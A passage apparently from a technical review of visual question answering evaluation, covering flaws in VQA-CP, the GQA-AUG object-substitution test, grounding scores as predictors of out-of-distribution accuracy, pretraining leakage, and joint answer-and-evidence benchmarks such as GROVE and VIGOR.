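Tests such as VQA-CP change answer frequencies, but they do not deliberately change which objects appear together. If knives lie next to fruit in the test photographs, a model that relies on the fruit to identify knives can still answer correctly. On VQA-CP v2, the FPVG metric classed 78% of LXMERT's correct answers as badly grounded, and 68% of its correct answers to open questions, which are harder to guess. Some of these are probably false alarms, but a model can answer some VQA-CP questions correctly without using the relevant object.

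In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), Teney, Kafle and colleagues identified three faults in how researchers had used VQA-CP. One is that most methods exploit the way the test was built. VQA-CP sorts questions by their first few words and their answers, so that answers common in training are rare in the test, and vice versa. To show how much a method can gain by exploiting this, the team wrote a program that ignores the image and picks answers at random, favouring those that were rare in training for questions with the same first words. It scored 83.3% on yes/no questions and 49.3% on number questions, better than every published method in their comparison, but only 0.02% on open questions.

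Another fault is choosing models by their test scores. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most researchers used the test set to tune settings and decide when to stop training. This can favor methods that exploit the reversed answers, even if their designers never intended that.

The remaining fault concerns accuracy on familiar data. Researchers usually measured it by training a second copy of the model on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced. That copy can behave quite differently from the one they tested on VQA-CP. Teney and colleagues demonstrated this by pairing training questions with random photographs and penalising UpDn for giving the original answer a high probability. The table shows the effect of a strong penalty:

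| Test | Ordinary UpDn | UpDn with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP test set | 38.8% | 55.4% |
| VQA-CP test set, open questions only | 44.0% | 44.2% |
| Held-out questions from the VQA-CP training set | 64.7% | 54.2% |
| VQA v2, after retraining on it | 59.9% | 57.2% |

The headline gain of 16.6 points comes almost entirely from yes/no and number questions. The same model lost 10.5 points on the held-out questions, but the usual check on VQA v2 would have shown a loss of only 2.7. Teney and colleagues therefore recommend holding out 8,000 training questions, testing the same model on both sets, and focusing on open questions. They also recommend tuning the baseline as carefully as the new method.

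### Changing the object and expecting the answer to follow

Reich and Schultz built a test, GQA-AUG, that is much harder to pass without using the relevant object. They started with 16,000 open GQA questions whose answer names an object in the image. They kept each question but replaced the object, in turn, with up to ten others from the same category, which produced 156,000 new test cases. If the answer was "cat", for example, they changed the regions that represent the cat to represent a dog, and the correct answer became "dog". A model that relies on the question or the background will probably keep answering "cat".

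The table shows accuracy averaged over five training runs. MAC is a model that attends to the image in several steps. VLR looks up its answers by rule and needed no training of this kind.

| Model | Original questions | Changed objects | Original questions, after infusion | Changed objects, after infusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 41.95% | 13.79% | 42.17% | 58.66% |
| UpDn | 40.09% | 16.27% | 41.67% | 64.36% |
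| MMN | 43.09% | 21.07% | 43.77% | 59.86% |
| MAC | 40.44% | 15.79% | 40.83% | 63.91% |
| VLR | 39.08% | 81.23% | not applicable | not applicable |

VLR scored 81% on the changed inputs, so they usually contain enough information, and LXMERT scored only 13.79% because it failed to use it. Training with information infusion, which corrects or adds the relevant objects, raised LXMERT's score to 58.66%. It also reduced the share of LXMERT's correct answers that were badly grounded from 35% to 7%. Infusion doesn't change how often each answer appears in the training data, so better guessing cannot explain the gain.

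After infusion, LXMERT did better on the changed questions than on the original ones because the original questions still contain the detector's mistakes, whereas the edit guarantees that the input names the right object. The 58.66% therefore reflects LXMERT's performance when the object is labeled correctly, and the detector often labels it wrong.

The symbolic regions also make the test easier than one that uses real images. To turn a cat into a dog, the software replaces one word vector with another, and the model can answer by finding the right region and copying its name. The same test on an ordinary LXMERT would require regions from photographs of real dogs, or an edited photograph.

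Another concern is that the training resembles the test. Infusion writes correct names into relevant regions, and GQA-AUG writes new names into them in much the same way. LXMERT may have learned partly to rely on regions with unusually clean descriptions. The test also changes an average of 4.2 objects per question, so the new name may appear several times and stand out. FPVG can't rule this out, because the edited regions are also relevant.

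A useful control would be to correct the names of irrelevant objects during training. If LXMERT then did equally well on GQA-AUG, it would not have learned to select the object in the question. One could also change an irrelevant object in the test and check that the answer stays the same.

### Whether grounding scores predict shifted accuracy

Grounding scores would be especially useful if they could predict a model's accuracy on out-of-distribution data that nobody has collected yet. Ying and colleagues tested this kind of prediction with 100 UpDn models trained on CLEVR-XAI. On data with familiar answer patterns, they measured each model's accuracy and three grounding scores: accuracy with only the relevant regions, stability when irrelevant regions are added, and confidence when the relevant regions are hidden. They used 90 of the models to fit a formula for predicting out-of-distribution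 accuracy, tested it on the other ten, and repeated this 10,000 times with different splits.

Predictions from ordinary accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with the true results. Adding the three grounding scores lowered this to 0.852. On the models used for fitting, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.870 to 0.874, so the extra scores mainly helped the formula fit chance differences. Results were similar for UpDn on VQA-HAT and LXMERT on CLEVR-XAI. On GQA, however, the grounding scores raised the correlation slightly, from 0.859 to 0.875.

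Ordinary accuracy is therefore about as useful as the grounding scores for choosing between models for this kind of test. Ying and colleagues do not recommend their grounding scores as measures of generalisation. In the same study, however, individual answers were far more likely to be right when a faithful attribution pointed to the right object, so grounding is still relevant to correct answers.

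The result also depends on the choice of test. The scores had to predict accuracy on one that changed only answer frequencies, and the experiment included neither FPVG nor a test like GQA-AUG. Some of the models were also trained with losses that closely match the scores. For example, the uncertainty loss made UpDn unsure about almost every edited image, which gives it an excellent confidence score but is weak evidence of how it will handle new data.

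### Test questions in the pretraining data

LXMERT's pretraining data include questions from both VQA and GQA. If researchers rearrange either dataset into new training and test sets, the public LXMERT model may already have been trained on the test questions and their answers. For example, if "skiing" is a rare answer in the new training set but common in the test set, the model's weights may still reflect how often "skiing" was correct in pretraining. A random control or more seeds would not reveal this, because every version starts from the same pretrained weights.

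A clean test needs either other data, such as the CLEVR-XAI questions that Ying and colleagues used for LXMERT, or new pretraining. Reich and Schultz chose new pretraining, but they had less data and therefore needed their smaller model, so their results may not carry over to the public LXMERT. They applied infusion during both pretraining and fine-tuning for GQA-AUG, so the gain to 58.66% does not show that fine-tuning alone could repair an existing model.

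Annotations can also leak information about the test set. Teney and colleagues point out that the human attention maps used for HINT and SCR cover only some of the training questions, and that the answers to those questions are distributed more like the test set's. Training on those questions could shift a model's guesses toward the test set's answer distribution. A random control has to use the same questions to account for this.

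### The same checks for generative models

The protocol also works for generative models, with some changes. The control can use evidence boxes of the same number and size, moved to random places. Besides training accuracy, researchers should report results on tasks outside the training and how many objects the model names. If the repair trained attention or a logit-lens map, the grounding test should remove visual tokens instead. An equivalent of FPVG would hide everything except the annotated evidence, then hide only the evidence. Because the answers are free text, a judge would have to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

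One can run the shifted test by replacing the knife in the photograph with a fork and checking whether the model's answer changes to match. Evaluators should sample several responses per question and repeat the evaluation across several training runs.

Newer benchmarks make it easier to score the answer and its evidence together. TreeBench reports average accuracy and average box overlap separately. If a model gave the right answer to half of the questions and the right box for the other half, both averages would look respectable although no question had both. *VISTAQA* (2026) avoids this with a joint score called GROVE. For each question, a judge model gives the answer a score of 0 or 1, and the evidence gets

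evidence score = (sum of overlaps for matched regions) / max(regions marked, true regions).

GROVE is the geometric mean of the two scores, after smoothing that preserves some credit for partly correct responses. Suppose a model correctly answers "knife" and marks two regions, one overlapping the true knife by 0.8 and the other showing the orange. The evidence score is 0.8 / 2 = 0.4, and the joint score before smoothing is √(1 × 0.4), about 0.63. If the model had marked only the orange, this unsmoothed score would be zero, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5.

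For 314 of the 1,157 questions, the image contains no valid evidence. A model gets full credit for evidence on these questions only if it draws no region, so it can't gain by always drawing one. Most of the photographs come from existing datasets and may have been in a model's training data, but the questions are new.

GROVE scores the evidence a model marks, which may differ from the evidence the model used to answer. The benchmark also accepts systems that combine a general model with other tools. If a separate segmentation model draws the region, a good mask may do little to explain how the system reached its answer.

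VIGOR, the November 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, scores evidence maps derived from the model. It has 1,000 images with about 31 annotated concepts each. For the best model, the map's highest point fell on the right evidence in 38.7% of cases, compared with 5.7% for random maps. Newer models were not always better, as Qwen3-VL-8B scored 32.2% and the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 35.6%.

Low scores on VIGOR can come from a poor attribution method as well as from poor grounding. VIGOR's annotations don't depend on any particular attribution method, so researchers can score a repaired model with several methods. The object masks are the safest choice, because many of the colour and edge masks came from other models' attention maps. A high attention score on those masks may partly mean that the repaired model attends to the same places as those other models.
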